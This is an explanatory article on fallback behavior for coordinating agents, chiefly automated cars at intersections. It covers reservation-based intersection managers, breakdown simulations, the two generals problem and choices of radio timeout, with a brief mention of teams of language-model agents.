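# Fallback behavior for AI agents when coordination breaks down

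## What coordination and fallback mean for interacting agents

Fallback behavior is what an agent does by default when it can no longer rely on coordination. An agent here is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them with some independence, such as an automated car, an aircraft with its crew, or a program built on a language model. Agents coordinate when each chooses its action based on what it expects the others to do, usually by exchanging messages or following a shared rule. Coordination saves time and space because an agent that can count on its neighbors needs smaller margins, but it also makes the agent vulnerable when a neighbor stops behaving as expected.

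Two automated cars that reach a crossing without traffic lights at the same moment are about the simplest case of agents needing to coordinate, because they cannot both go. *A Survey on Intersection Management of Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Khayatian, Mehrabian and colleagues, 2020) reviews designs in which cars settle the order in one of two ways. In some, cars send requests to a coordinator, a central party that tells the others when to act (at a crossing, engineers call it an intersection manager). In others, cars broadcast their positions, speeds and arrival times to one another, and each car works out its own turn from the shared data. In many of the designs, cars go in order of arrival.

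If the two cars' clocks or position estimates disagree slightly, each car can calculate that it has the lower priority and give way, so neither moves (Aoki and Rajkumar, 2022, *A-DRIVE*). Both cars are then in a safe state, which *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines as one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. For this topic, it helps to add that the agent can stay in that state while the problem lasts. The two cars can do so, but they block the traffic behind them while they wait.

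The more agents depend on one another, the more their fallback behavior matters. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines trust as "accepted dependence" and measures system A's trust in system B by the extent to which A has no means of tolerating B's failures. By that measure, a car with no plan for when a neighboring car stops communicating trusts that car completely, even if its designers never considered the question.

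### How a peer can let others down

The simplest case is silent failure, in which an agent stops sending messages or acting, for example because its radio has died, and the others notice only its absence.

In a gray failure, an agent still responds but does its work less well. AWS's *Gray failures*, a guide from Amazon's cloud computing business, defines these failures as ones that different observers see differently. For example, at Aoki and Rajkumar's crossings, a car with a positioning error stops beyond the line. Its software places it outside the crossing, but the driver facing it sees a car in the way. Anyone who checked only the first car's status messages would find nothing wrong.

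An agent with an arbitrary fault may do anything, including sending different false messages to different peers. Arbitrary faults are also called Byzantine faults, after a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* describes a commander who sends an order to two lieutenants, who then compare notes. Lieutenant 1 has an order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports an order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, because he receives the same messages in both cases. The paper shows that with unsigned messages, a group needs at least 3m + 1 members to reach agreement despite m traitors, so it takes four members to withstand one traitor. Unforgeable signatures remove that limit, but they only prove who sent a message, so a car can still sign a message that gives a false position.

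Defection means deliberately breaking a cooperative arrangement to gain an advantage, as when a car enters an intersection out of turn to save its passenger ten seconds. Engineers do not always separate this from malfunction. Khayatian and colleagues report the term "rogue vehicle" for a car that disobeys the intersection manager or shares wrong information, deliberately or not. This grouping makes sense in the immediate situation, since the collision is the same either way. The difference matters afterwards because repairs can fix a malfunction, but preventing further defection requires an incentive to cooperate, which may come from the prospect of retaliation where the same parties keep meeting.

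Finally, a peer may work as its designers intended and still surprise the other agents. For example, a car may brake for a pedestrian whom the other cars cannot see. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) list a version of this among the ways teams of language-model agents fail. In their version, one agent acts on wrong assumptions about what another knows, wants or will do. They warn more generally that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

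Different causes of a coordination breakdown can look alike at first. The waiting car sees that the other car has not moved or answered. The other car's radio may have died, its computer may be running slowly, it may have promised the slot to someone else, it may be bluffing, or a child may be on the crosswalk.

If nothing limits how long a message or a computation may take, an agent cannot tell a dead peer from a slow one, however long it waits. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that under those conditions no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement if even one participant may stop unannounced. The result holds even when the network delivers every message correctly.

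Practical systems get around this by assuming something about time. They use a timeout, the waiting time after which an agent treats a silent peer as failed. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) describes one such scheme. Every process regularly sends the others a message to show that it is alive. If a peer's message doesn't arrive before the timeout, the waiting process adds that peer to a list of suspects. If the message arrives later, the process takes the peer off the list and lengthens the timeout for it to avoid repeating the mistake.

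In the agreement procedures that Chandra and Toueg designed, wrongly suspecting that a process has crashed can keep the processes from ever deciding, but it can't make them decide on different values. That guarantee comes from careful design, and other designs handle suspicion differently. Isis, an earlier toolkit for distributed programs, forced a wrongly suspected process to crash, which made the suspicion true. Neither approach carries over to cars at an intersection without some thought. A car that has stopped sending messages may still be rolling toward the intersection, so its neighbors need a fallback that always assumes a silent car may be there. The whole scheme also covers only peers that crash, and a peer that sends false messages on time will never trigger a timeout.

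### Stopping, or carrying on with less

Once an agent has detected a fault, in itself or in a peer, it can stop or it can continue in some reduced form. Stolte and colleagues found that engineers used the terms for these options inconsistently, often with no definition at all, and proposed the following:

- A fail-operational system keeps providing its function at full performance.
- A fail-degraded system keeps providing the function below normal performance. An example is the "limp home" mode of a combustion engine, which lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed.
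- A fail-safe system gives up the function and moves to a well-defined condition in which it remains safe.
- A fail-unsafe system cannot maintain a safe state.

The labels apply to a particular combination of faults, so a car may be fail-operational for one broken sensor and fail-unsafe for two. They also depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Stolte and colleagues give the example of an electronic steering system with two motors. Motor A develops a fault and switches itself to a state in which it exerts no force, so the motor has failed safe. The state of the steering as a whole then depends on motor B. If B alone can supply all the force the steering requires, the steering is fail-operational. If B can supply less than that but still enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If B cannot supply even that much, the car is unsafe even though motor A failed safe.

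The same reasoning applies when the parts of a system are whole vehicles. A stopped car may be safe for its passengers and still force other road users to swerve around it. Stolte and colleagues make this point about the minimal risk condition, the industry's term for the stable, stopped state an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot finish its trip. We cannot judge whether that state is suitable without considering nearby road users.

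### The crossing as a game

Game theory can be used to calculate what happens when neighboring agents have fallbacks too. In *NETS 412*, his lecture notes on algorithmic game theory, Roth (2017) uses the example of two cars at a crossing, with the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is car A's payoff and the second is car B's.

| | Car B stops | Car B goes |
|---|---|---|
| Car A stops | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
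| Car A goes | 1, 0 | −100, −100 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only its own. In the two obvious equilibria here, either A goes while B stops or B goes while A stops. Both would be fine, but nothing in the table favors one over the other. Two identical cars running identical software, with nothing to distinguish their positions, will follow the same strategy. The only equilibrium in which both cars use the same strategy is a mixed one, where each chooses at random whether to go or stop.

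Let p be the probability that car B stops. Car A gets 0 if it stops, whatever B does. If it goes, it gets 1 with probability p and −100 with probability 1 − p, for an average of 101p − 100. Car A randomizes only if both options have the same average payoff, so 101p − 100 = 0 and p = 100/101. Each car therefore goes with probability 1/101, a little under 1%.

Both cars stop in (100/101)², or about 98.0%, of meetings. Exactly one goes in about 1.96%. Both go, and collide, in about one meeting in 10,000. The average payoff to each car is zero, the same as if it had never left the stop line, so the cars lose the entire benefit of crossing. If they kept redrawing with the same odds until at least one moved, they would need about 51 rounds on average, and one in 201 of these standoffs would end in a crash.

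Raising the penalty for a crash from 100 to 10,000 leaves the cars' average payoff at zero. Each car then goes with probability 1/10,001, and both wait in 99.98% of meetings.

The numbers are illustrative, and the game is harsher than a real road because each car gets one blind choice, whereas real cars can creep forward, watch and brake. But the main result, that two independently cautious cars mostly wait, does not depend on the exact payoffs.

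A shared rule fixes this. Under California law (Public.Law, *Vehicle Code section 21800*), when two vehicles enter an intersection from different highways at the same time, the driver on the left generally yields to the one on the right. Both drivers can see who is on the right, so they need no messages. Neither gains by breaking the rule while the other follows it. The car with priority would drop from 1 to 0 by stopping, and the other would drop from 0 to −100 by going. One car crosses at every meeting, and a car that is on the right half the time averages 0.5.

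But by the same arithmetic, the car with priority gains by going only if the other car yields with a probability above 100/101, about 99%. If one car in fifty ignores the rule and nobody can tell which, the best reply in this game is always to stop, even with priority, so a 2% minority makes the rule useless for everyone. Real drivers do better because they can watch the other car slow down before they commit. Consistent with this, the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* gives drivers the right-of-way rules and, in the same paragraph, tells them never to assume that others will follow those rules.

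### When everyone follows the rule

Yielding to the right has a second weakness, which appears even when everyone follows the rule. If four cars arrive together, one from each direction, each has a car on its right, so each yields and nobody moves. The California DMV extends the rule to crossings with four stop signs, where this can easily happen, while the statute's wording covers two vehicles. University of Basel's *Deadlock*, a short teaching text, uses the four-way standoff to explain circular wait in computing, where each process holds something that the next one needs. Human drivers resolve the standoff by waving someone through, but for computer processes somebody has to program a way out in advance.

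Aoki and Rajkumar wrote a rule for breaking standoffs between cars. Each car limits how long it will wait, and if a standoff lasts longer than that, the cars compare a few facts by radio. A car already inside the crossing has priority over a car outside it, because the crossing has to be cleared. Among cars stuck inside, priority goes to the one that would find it hardest to back up, given the distance to the nearest passing place and the number of cars behind it. If all the cars are outside, as in the four-way case, they compare random numbers.

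Randomness works here, although it failed in the game, because the cars compare their draws. In the mixed equilibrium each car's draw is private, so both can draw "stop". Making the numbers public gives all the cars the same order to follow. Where human drivers are present and the cars can't compare numbers by radio, the automated cars use a further fallback. Each one watches the others and backs up when its own waiting limit runs out, with lower-priority cars backing up first.

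Whether a fallback is good depends on the fallbacks of the other agents. "When in doubt, wait" works well for a car if the other car goes, but if both cars wait, neither moves. If both follow "when in doubt, go," the result is worse because they collide.

Agents' fallbacks need to fit together, but they don't always need to be the same. Lamport and colleagues gave their lieutenants a default order, retreat, for when the commander sends nothing. This default is useful mostly because it is the same for everyone, since the generals' first requirement is to act alike. Cars at a crossing need to act differently, so a shared default fails unless it gives them different roles. The California DMV's rule for steep roads too narrow for two cars to pass does this. The car facing downhill backs up because it has more control in reverse, and both drivers can see which car that is.

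### Questions for any breakdown

Five questions help to compare cases as different as a crossing and a team of software agents.

1. Who notices the failure? It may be the faulty agent itself, a peer, a coordinator or a person watching. Detectors err in both directions, as Avižienis and colleagues point out: they raise false alarms, and they miss real faults.

2. What is the default? Agents may stop, slow down, keep following the last plan or switch to a simpler rule. Some have no default that anyone chose, and simply do whatever the software happens to do when a message fails to arrive.

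3. Can peers predict it? A sudden stop is much less dangerous to a driver who expects it. An agent that cannot announce its fallback, because the radio is the thing that broke, can still use one that the others already know.

4. What happens if everyone falls back at once? A common-cause failure is one event that makes many agents fail or fall back at the same time, such as a network outage or a bad software update. Extra copies of an agent offer little protection if all of them share the flaw. Reid and colleagues warn of this in teams whose agents run on similar language models, since an input that confuses one may well confuse the rest. The fallback itself can also become the hazard. One car that pulls over is a nuisance, and a hundred on the same street are a roadblock.

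5. How does normal work resume? Some agents restart when messages return, while others hold their safe state until a person resets them. Khayatian and colleagues add that a crossing may stay blocked, by a fallen tree for instance, in which case the cars need some way to give up on it and find another route.

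## Intersections run by reservation after a car breaks down

As the crossing game showed, two cars that have to guess what the other will do mostly wait. A coordinator can remove the guesswork by assigning each car its own path and time slot. Cars can then cross from all directions at once with small planned gaps between them, which works well until one stops in the middle. Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, designed such a system and simulated how a single broken-down car would affect it.

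### How a car reserves its path

In *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, Dresner and Stone (2008) compare their system to booking a hotel room. A guest gives an arrival time and a length of stay, and doesn't need to know how the hotel decides. In their system, a program in each car requests a reservation, and an intersection manager at each crossing accepts or refuses it.

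1. As the car approaches, it sends a request with its expected arrival time and speed, its lane, the turn it wants to make, its size, and how hard it can accelerate, brake and steer.
2. The manager simulates the trip. It divides the crossing into a grid of tiles (24 by 24 in some of the experiments) and works out which tiles the car would cover at each moment. It first assumes that the car speeds up as fast as it can on entering. If that path conflicts with another car's booking, it tries a constant speed.
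3. If either path is free, the manager reserves the tiles for those moments and sends a confirmation. The confirmation gives the arrival time, how early or late the car may be, and how it must accelerate inside the crossing. If neither path is free, the manager sends a rejection, and the car slows down and asks again.
4. A car that is going to miss its slot cancels the reservation. A car that has crossed may send a "done" message so that the manager can clear its records.

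The manager leaves a margin around each car in case it arrives slightly early, late or off-center. The margins are larger on the tiles at the edge, where a fast car might come up behind a slow one that has just turned out of the crossing. Using the larger margin on every tile would keep cars further apart, but Dresner and Stone decided against it because the close passes make the system efficient.

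No car may enter the intersection without a reservation, so a lost message doesn't put two cars on the same tile. If a request is lost, the car receives no confirmation and stays out. If a confirmation is lost, the manager holds tiles for a car that never received it, and those tiles go unused while the car slows and sends another request. Digital signatures let the receiver detect a corrupted message and treat it as lost. Dresner and Stone's stated aim was that a dropped message might make someone ten seconds late but should never cause a collision.

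The published rules seem to leave one gap. A car may ask to change its reservation, and if the manager agrees, the manager releases the old tiles. If the confirmation gets lost, the car keeps to its old slot, because the rules require it to follow the last confirmation it received, but the manager may have already given those tiles to another car. Holding both sets of tiles until the car replies would fix this but would waste some space.

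### Driving blind through planned near misses

The efficiency has a less visible drawback, because Dresner and Stone had to program their cars to ignore any vehicles that their sensors detected inside the crossing. On the open road, a car should brake when another cuts across a few meters ahead. In a reservation crossing, this is almost certainly a near miss that the manager planned, and a car that braked for it would leave its reserved tiles and might cause a real collision.

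Those sensors would have helped the cars avoid collisions. In simulations with no manager, cars with only a simple range sensor avoided many collisions, even in moderate traffic. Cars give up that protection under the reservation system. By Avižienis and colleagues' measure, a car in the crossing trusts the manager and every other car there almost completely.

### One stopped car

In *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles* (2008), Dresner and Stone simulated the breakdown of one car at a time and counted how many others crashed. To vary where the car broke down, they picked a random point inside the intersection and drew a horizontal and a vertical line through it. The first car to touch either line stopped instantly and stayed there. Any car that touched a crashed car also stopped instantly. Each simulation ran for another 60 seconds, and they averaged the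 counts over many runs.

The simulated traffic was deliberately heavy, close to the most the crossing could handle. A total of 5 cars arrived per second with three lanes from each direction, and 10 with six lanes. In some runs, simulated people drove 5% of the cars and used traffic lights under a version of the system called FCFS-Light. Traffic in those runs was a third as heavy.

The table gives the average number of crashed cars, including the one that broke down.

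| What the manager does | 3 lanes, all automated | 6 lanes, all automated | 3 lanes, 5% human | 6 lanes, 5% human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.9 | 90.9 | 19.3 | 49.3 |
| Refuses new reservations | 2.63 | 3.23 | 2.23 | 2.35 |
| Also sends a warning, which 60% of cars receive | 1.89 | 2.69 | 1.72 | 1.98 |
| Also sends a warning, which all cars receive | 1.36 | 1.77 | 1.22 | 1.50 |

When the manager did nothing, cars kept driving into the pile until it filled the crossing and extended into the incoming lanes. With six lanes, cars were still crashing when the 60 seconds ran out, so a longer run would have given a figure above 90.9. With either safety measure on, no car crashed more than 15 seconds after the breakdown.

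The runs with human drivers had smaller pileups. Dresner and Stone attribute this to the wider margins that FCFS-Light leaves for people and to the simulated people not entering the intersection blindly. But traffic was also much lighter, so these runs don't show whether a few human drivers make such an intersection safer.

Refusing new reservations accounted for nearly all of the improvement. At six lanes with only automated cars, it lowered the average from 90.9 to 3.23, which is 98% of the total drop to 1.77. In the other three setups, it accounted for between 94% and 98%. It is so effective because it doesn't depend on any message getting through. Approaching cars stay out by default, so the manager only has to stop granting requests.

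Refusing new reservations doesn't affect cars that already hold one. The manager can't revoke a reservation, since a car would have no incentive to acknowledge that it had lost its slot. For about three seconds after the breakdown, until the first cars without reservations stopped short of the crossing, damage built up as fast as if the manager had done nothing.

Refusing new reservations doesn't stop cars that already have one, so the manager also repeats the warning to every car and sends nothing else in the meantime. A car that can still stop before the crossing does so, even if it has a reservation. With six lanes, the warning reduced the average number of cars that crashed after the first one by about two thirds, from 2.23 to 0.77. When every car received it, the broken car was the only one to crash in 60% of the six-lane runs and 75% of the three-lane runs.

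Dresner and Stone also added up the squares of the speeds at which cars crashed, as a rough measure of damage. Refusing reservations cut this total by a factor of more than 25, and the warning halved what was left.

### Why the cars inside keep moving

The designers first considered having every car brake to a stop on receiving the warning. They dropped the idea because a car that would have cleared the intersection would instead stop inside it, where other cars could hit it. If the broken car is at the very edge, where others are unlikely to hit it, stopping the other cars inside the intersection makes the situation much worse.

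Cars already in the crossing keep following their reserved paths. The warning makes them use their sensors again, and they brake only if a collision looks imminent. The right default therefore depends on where a car is, because a car outside the crossing is safe once it stops, while one inside has to drive out to be safe.

The argument is convincing, but Dresner and Stone didn't test it. None of their setups has every car stop, so they give no figure for how much worse that would be. They also concede that they can't prevent a car from braking to protect its own passengers, even if this is worse for the vehicles overall.

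### Planning the escape in advance

If cars carry on and brake only at the last moment, each one has to improvise. *Evasion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections* (Au, Fok, Stone and colleagues, 2012) gives an example of how this goes wrong. Car B loses power in the middle of the crossing, and car A, which is heading for it, has to swerve. If A wrongly expects car C to turn left, A may turn left as well and hit C. A could turn right instead, but if a slow car is in the way there, A will hit something whatever it does.

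The solution is to reserve the escape route along with the path. The manager has a list of breakdowns whose effects it can predict, such as a tire blowout, a stuck gas pedal and a loss of power. When a car requests a slot, the manager simulates each breakdown at each moment of the car's trip. It works out where the broken car would end up and which cars would hit it before anyone could react. Then it searches for a set of instructions that would keep all the remaining cars from colliding.

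Each of those cars has eight options, which are to continue as planned or to brake while steering in one of seven directions, up to 60 degrees to either side. The manager tries combinations until one works, so in the worst case it has to check 8 to the power of the number of cars, which is 32,768 combinations for five cars and about a billion for ten. Au and colleagues expect the number of cars to be small, but that may be optimistic for a crossing as busy as the six-lane one in the 2008 experiment, where ten cars arrived every second.

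If the manager finds a plan for every simulated breakdown, it reserves the tiles those plans need. Otherwise, it rejects the request and the car has to try again. Plans for different breakdowns may share tiles because only one plan will ever run, assuming two cars don't break down at nearly the same time.

The plan can't protect cars until it takes effect, so a car right behind the broken one may hit it before the manager detects the breakdown. The plan is then meant to keep all other cars out of the wreck. To do this, the manager assumes that cars that collide stop within a circle around the point of impact. If detection takes longer than a set limit, or the breakdown isn't on the list, the cars have to improvise again.

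Au and colleagues tested the idea with two small robots, built on radio-controlled car frames, that approached an intersection at right angles to each other. When neither robot had a fault, both crossed safely. When the researchers cut the first robot's motors partway across, the second ran into it. In the last test, the first robot reported its fault and the manager instructed the second to turn left, which avoided a collision.

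This shows that the messages and the steering work in the easiest possible case, with one car to save and a broken car that reports its own fault at once. Au and colleagues left for later work the measurement of how much less traffic the crossing can handle when it keeps escape routes free. The loss could be large, since each reserved escape route takes up space that another car could have used. They credit the original system with reducing delay per car by two orders of magnitude compared with traffic signals and stop signs, which leaves room to give up some of that gain.

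### Would there be 80% fewer collisions?

Dresner and Stone concluded that automated cars using their system would reduce collisions at intersections by more than 80%, even though one breakdown can cause several cars to crash.

1. Take 3.23 cars per breakdown, the six-lane figure when no car receives the warning. Assume that a crash today involves only one car. Each crash is then 3.23 times as bad as one today.
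2. Assume that automation removes every crash caused by driver error, which they put at over 95% of the total. That leaves 5%.
3. Multiply 0.05 by 3.23 to get 0.16, or 84% fewer crashed cars than today.

The multiplication is right, and its first step is unfavorable to their own system, since many crashes at intersections today involve two or more cars. Au and colleagues cite the result as a 77% drop in vehicles per accident, which can't be correct because that number goes up in this calculation.

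The 95% figure is less well supported. Dresner and Stone take it from a federal report, Wierwille, Hanowski and colleagues (2002), *Identification and Evaluation of Driver Errors*. Its abstract gives driver error as the principal cause of 45 to 75% of crashes, depending on the source, and as a contributing factor in most. A later national survey, summarized in Safe Home Alabama's *Traffic Safety Facts 2015*, assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in 94% of crashes, which is closer to Dresner and Stone's number. But the critical reason is only the last event in the chain that led to the crash, and a better driver would not necessarily have prevented all of those crashes.

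The table repeats the calculation with each of these figures, keeping 3.23 cars per breakdown.

| Share of today's crashes that would remain | Change if a crash today involves one car | Change if it involves two |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Dresner and Stone) | 84% fewer crashed cars | 92% fewer |
| 6% (the 2015 figures) | 81% fewer | 90% fewer |
| 25% (Wierwille and colleagues, high estimate) | 19% fewer | 60% fewer |
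| 55% (Wierwille and colleagues, low estimate) | 78% more | 11% fewer |

An improvement is likely on most of these figures, but 80% is near the favorable end unless almost every crash involving driver error would disappear.

The estimate also assumes that the manager detects every breakdown immediately, as it did in the simulations, where the crashed car reported itself. When Dresner and Stone delayed the manager's reaction by five seconds, about as many cars crashed as when it reacted instantly but no car received the warning. With six lanes, a breakdown that the manager never detects leads to 90.9 crashed cars instead of 3.23. Based on their figures, missing 1% of breakdowns would bring the improvement below 80%, and missing 19% would eliminate it.

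A manager could use a timeout to notice when a car's "done" message is overdue. But the message is optional, cars gain nothing by sending it, and the pileup may have started by the time it is overdue. *Autonomous Intersection Management*, Dresner's 2009 dissertation, keeps the assumption of immediate detection and calls it "non-trivial".

Another assumption is that the software replacing human drivers makes no mistakes. Dresner and Stone write of a future with "infallible autonomous driver agents". If software faults caused even 1.2% as many crashes as happen today, the improvement would again fall below 80%, and at 26% there would be no improvement. The intersection manager can also fail. If it stops responding, it only blocks the crossing, but if it restarts with its list of reservations erased, it could reserve the same tiles for two cars at once.

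The experiment covers only cars that stop dead. Dresner and Stone chose this kind of breakdown to disrupt as much traffic as possible, and named locked steering, a blowout, a stuck accelerator and failed brakes as cases still to test. A car with a stuck accelerator keeps moving across tiles reserved for other cars, so there is no good reason to expect the same figure of 3.23.

### What later work did with these assumptions

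Au and colleagues made the most direct attempt to cover other breakdowns. Six years later, *Safe and Efficient Intersection Control of Connected and Autonomous Intersection Traffic* (2018) pointed out that most existing evasion plans still did not cover a car that suddenly stops inside the intersection, for instance because of a blowout. It offered two ways for the other cars to avoid a collision, depending on how wide the intersection is.

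*Infrastructure-based End-to-End Learning and Prevention of Driver Failure* (2023) describes an intersection manager that tracks the position and heading of approaching cars and estimates whether each one has a fault in its perception, decision-making or control. If so, it warns oncoming traffic before the faulty car arrives. The car doesn't have to report its own fault, which is an improvement on the 2008 setup. However, the method assumes that a fault lasts for the whole drive, so it can't predict when a car that has driven normally up to the crossing will lose power halfway across.

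Other researchers made the manager tolerate smaller errors. The dissertation *Safe and Robust Cooperative Algorithm for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* adapts existing designs to handle network and computing delays, cars that don't move quite as the manager's model predicts, outside disturbances, and one car that ignores its instructions.

Vehicles that lose the connection still usually have to stop. *A Roadside Unit for Infrastructure Assisted Intersection Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a system that reduced acceleration and braking at an intersection by up to 75%. Its developers still need a way to keep it operating after a lost connection without full stops or human help. That would change it from a fail-safe system to a fail-operational one, in the terms Stolte and colleagues proposed.

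Another option is to remove the manager and have cars coordinate directly with one another. *A low-cost Framework for Decentralized Autonomous Intersection Management* (2023) notes that this avoids a single point of failure, but the cars need a lot of bandwidth to reach agreement and must rely on their own limited computers.

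## Crossing without a central manager when messages are lost

Cars that settle the crossing order among themselves must do so by radio, and radio messages are sometimes lost. This limits what two parties can agree on, whatever procedure they use. Computer scientists explain the limit with the two generals problem, which *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* credits to Gray (1978).

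Two generals camp on hilltops above the same valley. They win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only by messengers, who may not get through. General A sends a message proposing dawn. A will not attack without knowing that it arrived, so B sends a confirmation. But B can't be sure that the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm the confirmation, and so on. As *A computer scientist looks at game theory* explains, each exchange adds another level of "A knows that B knows", but the generals are never both certain.

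*Simple Majority Consensus in Networks with Unreliable Communication* (2021) gives a version of the proof, which considers the last message to arrive. Suppose some fixed procedure works, and take the case in which the generals attack after the fewest deliveries. Say A sent the last message that arrived. A hears nothing afterwards, so A would attack even if that message had been lost. B would then have to attack without it, since otherwise A would attack alone. But then the generals would attack after one fewer delivery, which contradicts the assumption that the original case had the fewest. Generals can therefore attack safely only if they never needed to communicate.

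Halpern and Moses proved a blunter form of the result, which appears in *Common knowledge revisited*. If messages can be lost, any procedure that never lets one general attack alone also ensures that neither ever attacks.

### Why two cars can do better than two generals

Cars at a crossing only need to avoid going at the same time, which is much easier than the generals' problem of making sure that either both act or neither does. Suppose car A wants to turn left across the path of car B, which has priority. B decides to wait, then sends A a message saying so. If the message arrives, A turns. Otherwise, both cars wait. One message is enough because B doesn't need to know whether A received it.

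The cars may still have different records of what they agreed, but this is safe because the worst outcome is that both wait. It is safe only if B keeps its promise, since A could turn in front of a moving car if B went ahead after sending the message. B must also keep waiting until it learns from another message or its sensors that A has left. Published designs differ mainly in what a car does when it receives no message and in how long a promise to wait lasts.

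### Braking until the answer comes

Savic, Schiller and Papatriantafilou (2017), in *Distributed Algorithm for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections*, designed a procedure for two cars. Time runs in slots, for example of 100 milliseconds, and each car broadcasts one of three messages per slot:

- A heartbeat gives the car's position, speed and acceleration. The car sends it whenever it has nothing else to send.
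- An ENTER message, which the car sends as it nears the crossing, gives its lane, the lane it will leave by and its expected time to the crossing.
- An EXIT message tells the other car that it has left.

Once each car has the other's ENTER message, both can work out whether their paths conflict. If both are turning right, for example, neither has to slow down. If the paths conflict, the car with the shorter time to the crossing goes first, and ID numbers break ties. A heartbeat that follows an ENTER message also serves as an acknowledgment, because a car resumes sending heartbeats only after it has received the other's ENTER.

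A car that doesn't receive the message it expects repeats its own and starts to brake, just hard enough to stop before the area where the paths cross. It can always stop in time because the exchange begins while there is still enough room to brake. If the missing message arrives a moment later, the car has lost almost no speed. If nothing gets through for a long time, both cars stop, and once they regain contact they use their ID numbers to decide which goes first. One car may settle on an order slightly before the other does, but this is safe because the other is braking in the meantime.

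Without any losses, the cars agree in three slots, or 0.3 seconds. If one car misses one or two messages in a row, they need five slots, and if it misses three or four, they need seven. In general, the cars need 3 + 2⌈f/2⌉ slots when one of them misses f messages in a row, where the brackets mean rounding up. If both cars miss messages at once, the delay depends only on the longer run of losses.

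To estimate how often this happens, Savic and colleagues used measurements from General Motors test cars. Their fitted curve shows about 77% of messages arriving when the cars are 200 m apart on a road with obstacles such as tunnels and bridges. If losses are independent, the average delay at that distance is 0.35 seconds, barely more than with a perfect radio. Losses in bursts, as when a truck blocks the signal, cause longer delays. But even when each loss was followed by another 90% of the time, they found that the delay stayed well below the few seconds it takes to cross.

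These results depend on the generous assumptions that cars never lie, that they can always transmit, and that at least one heartbeat arrives before the negotiation starts. A car with a dead transmitter never announces itself, so the other car has no reason to expect a message from it.

### Falling back on sensors

A second paper by the same researchers, *Aiding Autonomous Vehicles with Fault-tolerant V2V Communication* (Savic, Schiller and Papatriantafilou, 2017), deals with longer radio failures. Cars drive on their cameras, radar and other sensors by default, and use the radio only to cross more efficiently. A car that detects no other cars near the crossing drives across carefully. If other cars are already negotiating, which they show with a special light, it waits for one of them to leave. Otherwise, it exchanges ENTER messages and acknowledgments with the cars in the other lanes.

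Each car counts the messages it misses. When the count exceeds a limit, F, the car goes back to relying on its sensors and stops transmitting. The other cars then miss its messages, so their counts rise past F and they switch too, without any car having to announce the switch. Once a car has switched, it doesn't return to radio negotiation at that crossing.

The weakness is that some cars may still be using the radio for up to 2F + 2 slots after others have stopped. Savic and colleagues say that a suitable F avoids collisions in this period, but they don't specify how the cars decide the crossing order once they all rely on sensors. The safety of the last fallback therefore depends on a part of the system that they neither designed nor tested.

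### How long to wait

Choosing F means choosing a timeout, which affects how much room a car has left to stop. *When Cooperation Should End* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit for comfortable braking at 3 m/s². At that rate, a car traveling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, needs 13.9² / (2 × 3), or about 32 m, to stop. If it keeps its speed while it waits for messages, it travels another 13.9 m each second.

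To be safe, the car should still be able to stop comfortably when the last car gives up on the radio. The table shows how far from the crossing the negotiation must start to allow this. The last column gives the chance that a burst of losses makes a car give up on a radio that would have recovered, assuming that 77% of messages arrive and that each lost message has a 90% chance of being followed by another.

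| Missed messages allowed (F) | First car gives up after | Last car gives up after | Negotiation must start at | Chance of a needless switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 s | 1.2 s | 49 m | 14% |
| 15 | 1.6 s | 3.2 s | 77 m | 5% |
| 30 | 3.1 s | 6.2 s | 118 m | 1% |

A short timeout makes cars abandon a working radio, while a long one requires them to make contact early, which may be impossible in a town. In simulations with roadside transmitters in *LAST-V2X* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), coverage depended far more on how strongly buildings blocked the signal than on transmission power.

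Savic and colleagues suggest F = 15, which they calculate would keep the radio in use in at least 95% of cases. But their formula counts only bursts of exactly 16 losses, and longer bursts also make a car switch. Including longer bursts lowers the figure to about 92% for cars 400 m apart among obstacles, with the same 90% chance of repeated losses.

The choice of timeout matters much less if a car brakes from the first missed message, as in the two-car procedure. A car 77 m away at 50 km/h needs to brake at only about 1.3 m/s² to stop in time. If it starts braking at once, a timeout that is too long delays the car but doesn't bring it into the crossing. In the second procedure, a car that misses a message only repeats its own, which seems worse.

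### Knowing who is there

A car that receives no messages may be alone at the crossing, or its radio may have failed. *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (Casimiro, Ekenstedt and Schiller, 2019) therefore requires a car to have identified the vehicles present before it may request to cross.

1. Every car regularly reports its position and speed to an online service. For each car and each turn it might make, the service lists the other cars that have priority and could arrive in time to matter. This list is the car's membership.
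2. The car checks that the list is fresh, meaning that the oldest report behind it is recent enough, and that every car on it is within radio range. If either check fails, the car must wait. If the list is fresh and empty, it has nobody to ask and may go.
3. Otherwise, it sends a request to every car on the list. Each of those cars predicts when both would be in the crossing and replies with a grant if the times don't overlap. A car can hold only one grant to another car at a time.
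4. The car goes only if every car still on its list has sent a grant. If any refuses or fails to answer in time, it withdraws the request and tries again later.
5. After crossing, it sends a release. If the release goes missing, the waiting cars can use position data to work out that it has left.

The freshness rule works particularly well when a car goes silent. Its last report gets older, so every list that includes it goes stale, and the cars that need its permission have to wait. But a car that never reported, such as an ordinary car with no radio, is never on a list. The design also brings back some dependence on a central service, since no car can get a fresh list if the online service fails. Cars then wait, which is safe but blocks the crossing.

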